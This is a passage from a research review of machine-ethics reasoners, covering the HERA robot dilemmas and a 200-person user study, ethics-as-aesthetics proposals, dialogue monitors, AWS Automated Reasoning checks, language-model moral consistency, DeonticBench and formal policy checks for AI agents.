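The reminder is the only plan that all three principles permit, which fits the idea behind HERA that agreement among principles has value. But no principle permits only the reminder. The deontological robot is also allowed to do nothing, and the utilitarian robot is also allowed to lie, because the utilitarian principle compares only final states and ignores the −1 for lying. A robot would need at least two of the principles to select the reminder, which nearly everyone would recommend.

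Some of the other permitted changes are much less attractive than a reminder. If the robot may change how bad something is, the quickest way to make lying permissible under the deontological principle is to raise its value from −1 to 0. The researchers describe this kind of change as explaining that a consequence is not as bad as it seemed, which is sometimes reasonable. But the procedure requires only that the new plan be permissible in the new situation, so an excuse would work as well as a good explanation. Postponing an event has a similar problem, since slowing the train in the model does not slow it in the mine. Health insurance might spare future patients Heinz's choice, but his wife is already ill.

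The most useful alteration is an action that the robot can really take, and ordinary planning software, which already searches for combinations of actions that reach a goal, could find it without any special creative step. If the software's library included "remind", "offer to exercise together" and "ring his daughter", and its programmer had banned lying, it would find a truthful way to motivate Mr Smith. Nobody seems to have run a fair test of the first claim. Such a test would give two planners the same large library of household actions, add an ethical reasoner to one and a short list of banned actions to the other, and have people judge the plans.

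### Two hundred people and four answers

Lindner and colleagues tested how people react to creative answers. They recruited 200 people through the online research platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of three dilemmas: the coal mine, the lie to Mr Smith, or the child who wants to watch a forbidden film. Participants read the dilemma and watched four short videos in which the robot Immanuel gave a fatalistic, a utilitarian, a deontological and a creative answer. They then chose the answer they preferred and the version of the robot they found most appealing.

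| Preferred answer | Fatalistic | Utilitarian | Deontological | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine (64 people) | 9 | 12 | 4 | 39 (60.9%) |
| Lying (73 people) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 57 (78.1%) |
| Child-minding (63 people) | 2 | 11 | 31 (49.2%) | 19 (30.2%) |

The researchers had predicted this pattern. In their earlier study, people were uncertain about the mine and the lie but confident that the robot should obey the child's parent, and the researchers expected creativity to be most welcome where people were uncertain. The creative answer's lead in the first two groups is too large to be chance, but the deontological answer's lead in the third is less secure. The published test shows that the 63 people did not choose evenly among four answers, but a direct comparison of the 31 with the 19 gives p ≈ .12.

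In the earlier laboratory study, students had only two options, and 16 of the 30 thought the robot should lie to Mr Smith. In the online study, which offered more answers, only 4 of 73 people preferred the utilitarian answer of lying. In the mine dilemma, 24 of 30 students supported switching the train, compared with 12 of 64 people online. The two samples differ in other ways, but the extra answers probably account for most of the change. If so, many people who endorse a lie in a two-option dilemma merely think it better than leaving Mr Smith ill, and developers should be careful about treating their answers as permission for robots to lie.

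People may have preferred the creative answers for their better outcomes rather than their creativity. This is an inference from the model, because the study did not separate the two. In the model, lying has a total value of 3 − 1 = 2, doing nothing −3 and reminding 3. The reminder gives Mr Smith all the benefit of the lie without the dishonesty, so anyone who cares about his health and about honesty has reason to prefer it, even if it is unoriginal. The same presumably holds for an answer in which all five miners survive.

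The child-minding results fit this explanation. In the laboratory, the median blame for a robot that refused to show the film was 0, so a creative answer had hardly any blame to remove, and most people did not choose it. But the results also fit the researchers' explanation that creative answers appeal to people who have no clear preference. To distinguish between the explanations, a study could present the reminder to some participants as one of the robot's ordinary options and to others as the robot's own clever idea. It could also include an original answer whose outcome is no better than that of the lie.

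Part of the appeal may also come from wishful thinking. In the story, Mr Smith is very hard to motivate, but in the model the reminder always works. If it worked with probability *q*, its expected value would be 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 3. Assuming that the lie never fails, this exceeds the lie's value of 2 only if *q* is above 5/6 (about 83%). A sensible robot would try the reminder first anyway, since little is lost if it fails. If it does fail, the original dilemma returns, and the study does not show what people would want the robot to do next.

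### Liking the robot and liking its answer

When asked which robot was best described as creative, about 76% of participants across the three groups picked the version the researchers intended. In every group, more people also chose the creative version as the most appealing robot than chose any other, with 39 of 64 people choosing it for the mine, 54 of 73 for the lie and 27 of 63 for the film. For the film, its lead over the deontological robot, which 17 people chose, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .17).

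Participants did not always agree with the robot they found most appealing. In the child-minding group, 27 people found the creative robot the most appealing, but only 19 preferred its answer. The utilitarian robot would let the child watch the film, and 39 of the 63 chose it as the version best described as a companion, though only 11 wanted it to let the child watch. They most often chose the deontological robot as an adviser. This makes sense if people think a companion sides with the child and an adviser with the parent, but it means that a robot's ratings depend a good deal on which role people are asked about.

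Oddly, 48 people in the same group said the utilitarian robot was the most principled, although it was the one that would overrule the parent. Perhaps they thought sticking to a calculation was a kind of principle. Lindner and colleagues don't explain the result. It is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires that use words like "principled" to measure moral trust.

The study is also relevant to HERA's claim that different ethical principles can give robots different personalities. Of the 200 participants, 175 (87.5%) said yes when asked whether the four versions represented different personalities. However, the videos differed in what Immanuel said, and the question was leading. People would probably also see different personalities in four robots that gave different opinions about football. A better test would ask participants to describe the robots without prompting them about personality.

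The participants judged prepared videos, not working software. In the lying case, the published procedure would not have produced the answer that 78% of them preferred. Their choices are good evidence that people want robots to look for harmless alternatives, but no evidence that an ethical reasoner can find one.

### Ethics as a kind of taste

Research on computational creativity offers a different way to combine the two fields. A program that writes sonnets typically produces many candidates and keeps those that score well on some measure of quality. Ventura and Gates proposed in 2018 that a robot could choose its own behaviour in the same way. *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity* (Brown and Ventura, 2022) explains that the proposal has two levels.

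At the base level, the system considers possible behaviours and uses an ethical theory to judge how novel and valuable each one is, much as an artist uses taste. Ventura and Gates considered several classical theories and concluded that choosing between them was problematic. At the second level, another creative system therefore invents sets of ethical principles and judges them by their novelty, usefulness, fairness, generality and comprehensibility.

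The base level closely resembles Winfield's consequence engine, which also generates candidate actions and filters them by their ethical value. The base level adds a preference for novelty, which would be unwelcome in much of a care robot's work, such as managing a patient's insulin. Novelty is useful mainly when the familiar options are all bad, as in Mr Smith's case, so a designer would want to limit it to those situations.

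The second level is more ambitious but faces a similar difficulty. Someone who can't choose between utilitarianism and deontology must instead decide how much weight to give fairness against comprehensibility when comparing theories, and utilitarians and deontologists will probably disagree about that too. GenEth is perhaps the closest working program to this level, since it produces principles that people can read. But it accepts a principle because it fits ethicists' judgments of particular cases, and does not look for novelty.

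Brown and Ventura report that the 2018 paper offered no practical implementation. Their own paper is also theoretical, so it could not include a test on users. They mainly argue that ideas from computational creativity could help people design ethical systems, which is the reverse of the claim that ethical reasoners help creative software.

### Can a computer measure the beauty of a moral code?

Brown and Ventura want an ethical system to be short, general, consistent and somewhat novel. They try to make these criteria precise with measures that Mondol and Brown proposed in 2021 for creative products of any kind, from jokes to theorems.

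The measures start from Kolmogorov complexity K(*s*), the length of the shortest program that prints a text *s*. A million ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program can do little better than list them all. Neither text has much value, so complexity alone does not measure value.

Mondol and Brown therefore use logical depth, which is the time that the shortest programs need to produce the text:

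depth(*s*) = the least running time of any program that prints *s* and has length at most K(*s*) + *c*

Here *c* is a small allowance. The ones and the random digits are both shallow, since short programs print them quickly. A text is deep if it has a short description that takes a lot of computation to unpack, which is meant to capture the idea that much thought went into it. They count a work *s* as novel if knowing earlier works *T* doesn't help describe it, meaning that K(*s*|*T*), the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when given *T*, is about the same as K(*s*).

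The same idea applies to law, where a judge uses a code, its commentaries and the evidence to reach an outcome and a justification. Under a good code, an ordinary case should need very little extra information to get from the evidence to the judgment, and only unusual cases should need long arguments. Brown and Ventura regard the justification as the more creative part, because there are usually few possible outcomes. In HERA's dilemmas, too, a robot has only two options but could give many reasons for either.

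Brown and Ventura show that these measures don't indicate whether a code is good. No program can calculate them exactly for every text, either. A charlatan can also make a trivial code look deep by generating it with a program that wastes time on useless steps. A highly compressed, elegant system could decide disputes about enslaved people without questioning slavery. A civil code that awards every disputed property to the wrong party is almost exactly as complex as one that awards it to the right party.

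Vanderelst and Winfield's robots are a physical example of the last point. The helper's and saboteur's programs differed by roughly a minus sign, so they would score nearly the same on a measure of complexity.

Brown and Ventura consider requiring new codes to agree with past decisions, but note that this gives up much of the novelty they wanted. They conclude that a measure of elegance must operate within limits set by fairness and by the decisions' effects on people. They suggest simulating many agents that follow a proposed code, such as cars under new traffic laws, and examining the results. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the ethical evaluation to the fairness limits and the simulation.

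Elegance might still help people spot errors in a set of rules, and this would be much easier to test. The faults in the rehabilitation robot's nine rules were hard to see because of how the exceptions were nested. Researchers could write two sets of rules that give identical verdicts, one shorter and more regular than the other, plant the same errors in both, and count how many a group of nurses finds. If the nurses found more errors in the tidier set, designers would have a good reason to care about elegance.

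### Stories with morals

Storytelling is well suited to trying moral reasoning in creative software because a character's choices can drive the plot and no real person is harmed. In *Prospective Storytelling Agents* (2010), Gonçalo Lopes and Luís Moniz Pereira describe a prototype they built, in which a robot sets out to save a princess in a three-dimensional virtual world. The robot has moral rules and reasons about possible futures.

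This ethical reasoner has been implemented in a creative setting, so it is further along than the theoretical proposals. The working prototype shows that moral rules can steer a character through a story. To test whether the rules improve the story, a study would need to ask an audience to compare it with a version in which the robot follows a fixed script or takes the safest route to the castle. It isn't obvious that the rules would improve the story, since many good stories depend on characters who behave badly.

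Among recent conference papers, *Fairness as a Creative Resource* (Rabonato and Berton, 2025) comes closest to measuring an effect, and it does so with a language model. Rabonato and Berton asked the free version of Claude for short stories on three subjects: an accidental time traveller, a child who finds a mysterious object, and a party in an unfamiliar place. They requested each story twice, the second time adding the sentence "The narrative should show concern for justice and diversity." They measured lexical variety with a score that is higher when a text repeats fewer words.

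| Story | Words | Named characters | Lexical variety | References to identity or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time travel, plain | 597 | 1 | 176.5 | 0 |
| Time travel, with the sentence | 617 | 3 | 183.6 | 5 |
| Mysterious object, plain | 364 | 2 | 135.5 | 1 |
| Mysterious object, with the sentence | 528 | 3 | 152.9 | 5 |
| Party, plain | 464 | 1 | 146.7 | 1 |
| Party, with the sentence | 551 | 6 | 169.6 | 14 |

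Lexical variety rose by between 4% and 16%, but three pairs of stories are very weak evidence. If the added sentence made no difference, all three scores would still rise one time in eight. A language model also writes a different story each time, and there was only one story per prompt, so we can't tell how much the scores would have varied if the prompt had stayed the same. The increase in references to identity and culture shows mainly that Claude followed the instruction.

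Even a reliable increase might have nothing to do with ethics, because any extra requirement gives a model more to write about. An obvious control would be a sentence of the same length asking for concern with, say, weather and food. Rabonato and Berton acknowledge that their sample is small and that lexical variety is not a direct measure of creativity. They designed a questionnaire for readers but have not yet used it. The experiment also tested an instruction to a language model rather than an ethical reasoner.

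Other papers from the same 2025 conference give reasons to doubt that variety is a good measure of creativity (abstracts in Association for Computational Creativity, *Accepted Papers*, 2025). Rick, Heyman and colleagues found that people who saw a more diverse set of ideas chose more diverse ideas and were more satisfied, but evaluators found the chosen ideas less innovative. Morain and Ventura found that sophisticated prompts for jokes, poems and very short stories did not produce significantly more creative results than basic ones. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared stories by 60 language models and 60 people. Non-expert readers rated the models' stories as more creative, but automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity favoured the human writers, and experts generally agreed with those measures. A reader study of Rabonato and Berton's stories could therefore give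 different results depending on whether the readers are experts.

None of the long-paper abstracts from that conference describes a test of an ethical reasoner. Of the 2025 titles in the Association for Computational Creativity's *Bibliography* (2013), which the association keeps up to date, only Rabonato and Berton's names an ethical criterion. The 2026 conference had 27 full papers and 38 short ones (Association for Computational Creativity, 2026). *Theory as Architecture*, which won its best-paper award, argues for building aesthetic frameworks into AI art systems instead of using them only for evaluation. This resembles Ventura and Gates's idea of making a standard of judgment part of the creative process, but the standard is aesthetic, not ethical. It is still unclear whether any of the other 2026 papers measured the effect of an ethical reasoner.

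## What do deployed applications use instead, and would an ethical reasoner improve on it?

The ethical reasoners described so far have mostly stayed in laboratories, and none of the more recent projects, such as METHAD and SLEEC@run.time, reports routine use. But this evidence comes from published research rather than a survey of products, so it could miss, for example, a manufacturer that has put an ethical governor in a care-home robot. Finding out would mean asking suppliers, care homes and hospitals directly.

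Designers have simpler options than an ethical reasoner. They can build in fixed safety rules, such as a speed limit, or leave the decision to a person, as with the emergency-call adviser Corti. Chatbot developers can also train a language model on principles written in ordinary language. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) names Constitutional AI as one of the leading methods of this kind. With this method, developers write a list of principles, have the model revise its own answers to fit them, and train it on the revisions.

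A model trained this way isn't an ethical reasoner, because no separate component checks each new answer against the principles. But it is a much stronger baseline than a chatbot with no moral training, and anyone proposing an ethical reasoner for a chatbot should have to show that the reasoner does better than such a model.

### A monitor for customer service

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes an ethical reasoner designed for an ordinary business. It monitors an online customer-service chat and warns the person or chatbot answering the customer when a reply breaks the company's code of ethics.

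In their worked example, a customer asks about the features of ProductX and the agent replies that it is environmentally friendly. One program extracts the reply and another translates it into a logical fact. A third then applies this rule:

an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and nothing shows that the slogan is relevant

The system has no fact stating that environmental friendliness is relevant to ProductX, so it treats it as irrelevant, and a fourth program sends the agent a warning. Adding the missing fact removes the warning. This is a sensible way to handle incomplete knowledge, but the example is an odd choice. The customer asked for features, and many customers would count environmental friendliness as one, so the warning is doubtful even though the logic worked as designed.

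If no rule covers a case, a human expert labels it ethical or unethical, and the system learns a new rule by inductive logic programming, the technique MedEthEx uses. The developers tested the prototype on a set of examples they call very small, and their translator could handle only simple sentences. They published the code and set up a website to collect more examples, but said the system needed substantial improvement and comprehensive testing before it could be marketed. They report no trial with a company, and it is unclear whether the project went any further.

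### Checking a chatbot against a policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, now sells a similar tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a written policy. The checks became generally available in August 2025. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains how they work.

A customer first uploads a document, such as a lender's rules for approving mortgages. Language models turn it into variables, such as the down payment and credit score, and logical rules that connect them. The customer reviews the rules and tries them on sample questions. Once the chatbot is running, a language model translates each question and answer into the same variables, and the software checks the result against the rules. An answer is

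- **valid** if it follows from the rules and the stated facts,
- **invalid** if it contradicts them, or
- **satisfiable** if it could be true or false, depending on facts that nobody has stated.

The software can also report that a translation is ambiguous or that a problem is too complex. Like Dyoub and colleagues' monitor, it only reports what it finds, so the customer's application must decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

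AWS has worded its claim of 99% accuracy in different ways. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the figure in its title without describing the test cases or the scoring. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), published the same month, narrows the claim to accuracy "at detecting correct responses". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure.

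A checker can be 99% accurate at detecting correct responses and still approve wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. A checker that approves 99% of the correct answers and half of the 100 wrong ones approves 941 in total (891 correct and 50 wrong), so about 5% of the approved answers are wrong. The half is an invented figure, and the real one may be far lower. "Up to" also means that 99% is a maximum, not an average.

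According to *VERAFI* (2025), the product implements a method from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). Most of that paper's authors work for AWS, so the paper isn't an independent evaluation either. One search of a preprint archive found no independent test of the product, though one may exist elsewhere.

There is equally little evidence that users benefit. AWS says a project with the consultancy PwC on managing power cuts brings faster responses and better outcomes, but gives no response times. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, apparently a repost of an Amazon article, mentions customers in six industries, which suggests real use but isn't evidence of benefit.

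### Why compliance is not ethical judgement

A valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy accepts doctors' notes and has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the software may return a valid result. The customer can add that variable, but only if they anticipate this kind of fraud.

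The policy may also be wrong. If a lender's policy was to refuse everyone from a poor neighbourhood, the software could prove that each refusal complied, but any ethical objection to the policy would have to come from outside the software. HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), apparently another Amazon repost, states that the technique "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment".

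The boundary between AWS's software and an ethical reasoner is not sharp, however. A hospital could upload a rule that staff may not reveal a diagnosis to a visitor without the patient's consent. The software would then be applying an explicit ethical rule to a described situation, much as SLEEC@run.time does. The people who wrote the rule would have done the moral thinking, as with most of the governors described earlier. AWS sells a way to apply rules that somebody has already settled, which may be all that many businesses want.

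### Do language models contradict themselves?

Explicit rules are attractive because they always give the same verdict on the same input. Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether language models are as consistent. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a dying woman with dementia who wakes every morning and asks for her dead husband. They then wrote 36 prompts, nine for each scenario, with three based on deontology, three on utilitarianism and three on virtue ethics.

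Three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered every prompt. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is possible, necessary or obligatory. The researchers then checked the three answers in each set for contradictions, two at a time.

They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. This figure comes from the deontological prompts about the woman with dementia, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Counting every pair in their results gives a much lower rate:

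| Slant of the prompts | Conflicting pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarian | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |
| All | 19 of 108 | 18% |

(The paper prints averages of 22% for the utilitarian prompts and about 14% for virtue ethics, which don't match its own rows.)

Even 18% would be a concern if the contradictions were genuine, but some are doubtful. In the dementia scenario, one prompt says that lying violates a universal duty and asks if this is morally correct. Another says that telling the truth puts a rule above protecting a vulnerable person and asks if that is correct. These are different questions, and a thoughtful person might well answer them with a different emphasis.

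The two answers in the researchers' main worked example don't contradict each other in the usual sense either. One of Llama's answers made the morality of the choice depend on motives and consequences, and the other made it depend on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long term. These were translated as *M* ↔ *B* and *M* ↔ O(*W* ∧ *E*), where *M* stands for the choice's moral correctness and O means "it is obligatory that". Both formulas can be true at once. Nokhiz and colleagues treat them as inconsistent because the first describes a state of affairs and the second an obligation, but that difference came partly from the translation.

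The study provides some evidence that small models are sensitive to framing, but little evidence about the much larger models that companies now sell. It also doesn't show that an ethical reasoner such as HERA would do better, because a modeller who hears the same case described first as a deception and then as a kindness might give HERA two different causal models.

### Answering directly or writing a program

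A better test is to have language models apply rules to questions with known right answers. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 such questions about American taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. A model could either answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to work out the answer.

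They tested eight general-purpose models on the harder questions. The table compares the models' direct answers with Prolog programs they wrote without seeing worked examples. For tax and baggage, the scores are the percentage of amounts that were correct. The others are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which weight both possible answers equally, so guessing would score around 50 if the answers were evenly split.

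| Task | Questions | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, Prolog | Models that did better with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Tax, true or false | 30 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 1 of 8 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 1 of 8 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2 of 8 |
| Housing law | 78 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 8 of 8 |

Prolog helped in 16 of the 40 comparisons. The margins of error are often around ±15 points, so many of the individual differences could be chance. Housing law is the only area where every model improved, but their Prolog scores there were still low, at 33 to 46.

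Worked examples sometimes improved accuracy greatly. OpenAI's o3 got 91% of the baggage fees right with them and 19% without. But the models that answered directly had no worked examples, so we can't conclude from the 91% that logic works better than plain language.

In a follow-up study, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tried to help the models without formal logic. They put the law in a file and let the models search it with ordinary computer commands and do the calculations in Python. On the tax-owed questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. Weaker models got worse, with Qwen3.5-35B falling from 34% to 11%. The open models scored almost nothing on baggage fees.

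Some of the gain may have come from extra reasoning, because the GPT models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off. A ten-minute limit may also explain some of the failures, since the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. Still, the better models improved a good deal without translating anything into logic.

Tax law suits formal logic very well because its rules are written down and the amount owed has a correct answer. If Prolog helps only some models on some tax tasks, developers shouldn't assume it will help with moral questions, where people dispute the rules themselves.

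### A valid proof from a wrong translation

A solver draws correct conclusions from the formulas it receives, but it can't check whether those formulas preserve the meaning of the original sentences. Suppose a hospital lets nurses tell a relative about a diagnosis if the patient consents. A patient says, "You can tell my son, I suppose, once I've spoken to him." If the software records this as "consents = true", it can validly prove that the nurse may tell the son immediately, even though the patient asked to speak to him first.

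In *DeonticBench*, many of the Prolog programs ran without trouble but gave the wrong answer. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. When these models worked out tax without examples, 52% of the errors came from misrecorded facts, such as a person's filing status, and 35% from applying the wrong rule. In housing law, over 90% came from applying the wrong rule. Prolog did make some failures easier to notice than direct answers did, because the user can tell something is wrong when a program fails to run.

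Part of the difficulty is that ordinary sentences are vague. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that a sentence may not correspond to any single formula, and that language models sometimes leave part of it out. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a medical pump whose alarm must sound if a bolus (a single large dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. The volume could mean the current dose or everything infused that day. A language model may translate one reading without flagging the other, so the paper's system screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it.

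Other researchers translate a formula back into English and then into logic again, and use a solver to check whether the two formulas match. This catches careless slips, but the software could misinterpret the sentence the same way twice. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) concludes that the best models now translate well with fairly simple prompts. It also concludes that solvers give rigorous but partial feedback, and that a language model can check the whole meaning but can't guarantee the result.

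### Choosing the logic

The kind of logic also affects what a program can prove. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) paired GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with a theorem prover and tried four logics. Standard first-order logic has no built-in notion of duty, so somebody has to add the rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. A modal logic called KD already includes that rule.

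The researchers used 103 cases, 47 of which involved patterns typical of bioethics. In one, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Each case came with a conclusion ("You ought to give this treatment") and an explanation. The language model translated them into logic, and the prover checked whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, the model could revise the explanation up to three times.

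GPT-4o with KD did best, reaching a valid proof in 77.67% of cases (80 of 103). First-order logic did better on commonsense cases but worse on ethical ones. The experiment compares the logics with each other, not with GPT-4o working alone, so it doesn't show that adding a prover improves the model's judgement.

A proof also does not show that the conclusion is right. When the proof about the feverish patient failed, GPT-4o added a premise. With KD, the premise was roughly that if the benefit of treatment is the main consideration and the reason against it no longer holds, you ought to treat. That fills the gap, and most people would accept it. But the system was given the conclusion in advance and could add premises until the proof worked. If it had been given the opposite conclusion, it could have tried "You ought to respect every refusal", and the prover would not have rejected that premise.

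### Language models and clinical dilemmas

Hospital staff with an ethical problem are now more likely to have access to a general chatbot than to a program like METHAD, so it matters how well chatbots handle such problems. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* describes an audit of five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered yes or no to each of 60 newly written dilemmas three times.

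This design measures how often models disagree with each other and with themselves, without requiring anyone to settle the right answer. But two models could agree perfectly and both be wrong. The researchers also used identical wording each time and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A doctor and a nurse would describe the same patient differently, so the models may vary more in practice than in the audit.

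*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) instead compared models' answers with human judgements in cases about patient autonomy. This is an expert-agreement test like the one for METHAD, with the same limits. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* tested three models with six styles of prompt on five scenarios of increasing ethical complexity. Five scenarios are very few, but varying the prompt is worthwhile because if one prompt produces better advice, a hospital can adopt it at almost no cost.

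Researchers could test whether an ethical reasoner helps by giving the 60 dilemmas to a language model alone, to the same model with a good prompt, and to the same model with a reasoner checking its advice. A language model could also extract the facts METHAD needs from the patient's notes. That would make METHAD much more convenient, but the language model would then make the most contestable judgements, such as whether a confused patient has the capacity to decide.

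### Are formal checks worth having?

The best argument for formal checks is that language models still make mistakes when they apply written rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading models and 5 specialised guard models on safety policies supplied in the prompt, and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depended on another. Checking the rules one at a time helped. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning and can't reliably check its own logic. The method translates each step of the model's reasoning into logic so that a solver can check it.

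Explicit rules are also easier to inspect and change. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system for reviewing confidentiality agreements. A language model answers small questions about what each clause says, and a logic program applies the company's policy to the answers. If the policy changes, someone edits a rule and reruns the tests. When the system makes a mistake, a lawyer can see whether the language model misread a clause or a rule was wrong.

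Some evidence suggests that formal tools help people. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that summarises exactly which requests a cloud-computing policy allows. In their user study, it raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%. No ethical reasoner has shown such a large or clear benefit, although this study concerns access to computers, where a policy's exact effect is a matter of fact. A similar tool might help a nurse see what a set of care rules would make a robot do, which is where the rehabilitation robot's nested exceptions caused problems.

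The opposing argument is that language models are improving quickly and will soon apply rules well enough on their own. *DAR* supports this, since the stronger models benefited from ordinary search tools. All the models in that study are already out of date. A second language model could also review the first one's answers, and nobody would have to maintain a set of formulas.

But better language models are also better translators, so progress helps both approaches. The translator that could manage only simple sentences in 2021 would be easy to replace today. A solver should help if the remaining errors come from combining the rules. But if models misinterpret the situation or choose the wrong rule, as they mostly did in housing law, the solver will carry the mistake through to the answer.

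An occasional error about baggage fees is tolerable, but one about a drug dose may not be, and a model that is right 99.9% of the time will still make about a thousand errors in a million decisions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an AI agent's actions before they happen and proves that each permitted action complies with a reviewed policy. Its guarantee holds only if the policy and the information it receives are correct. This could stop a care robot from exceeding a prescribed dose, provided that the robot reads the prescription correctly. It would not settle what the robot should do for Scheutz's patient, who wakes in agony while the supervisor is out of reach, unless someone had already written that decision into the policy.
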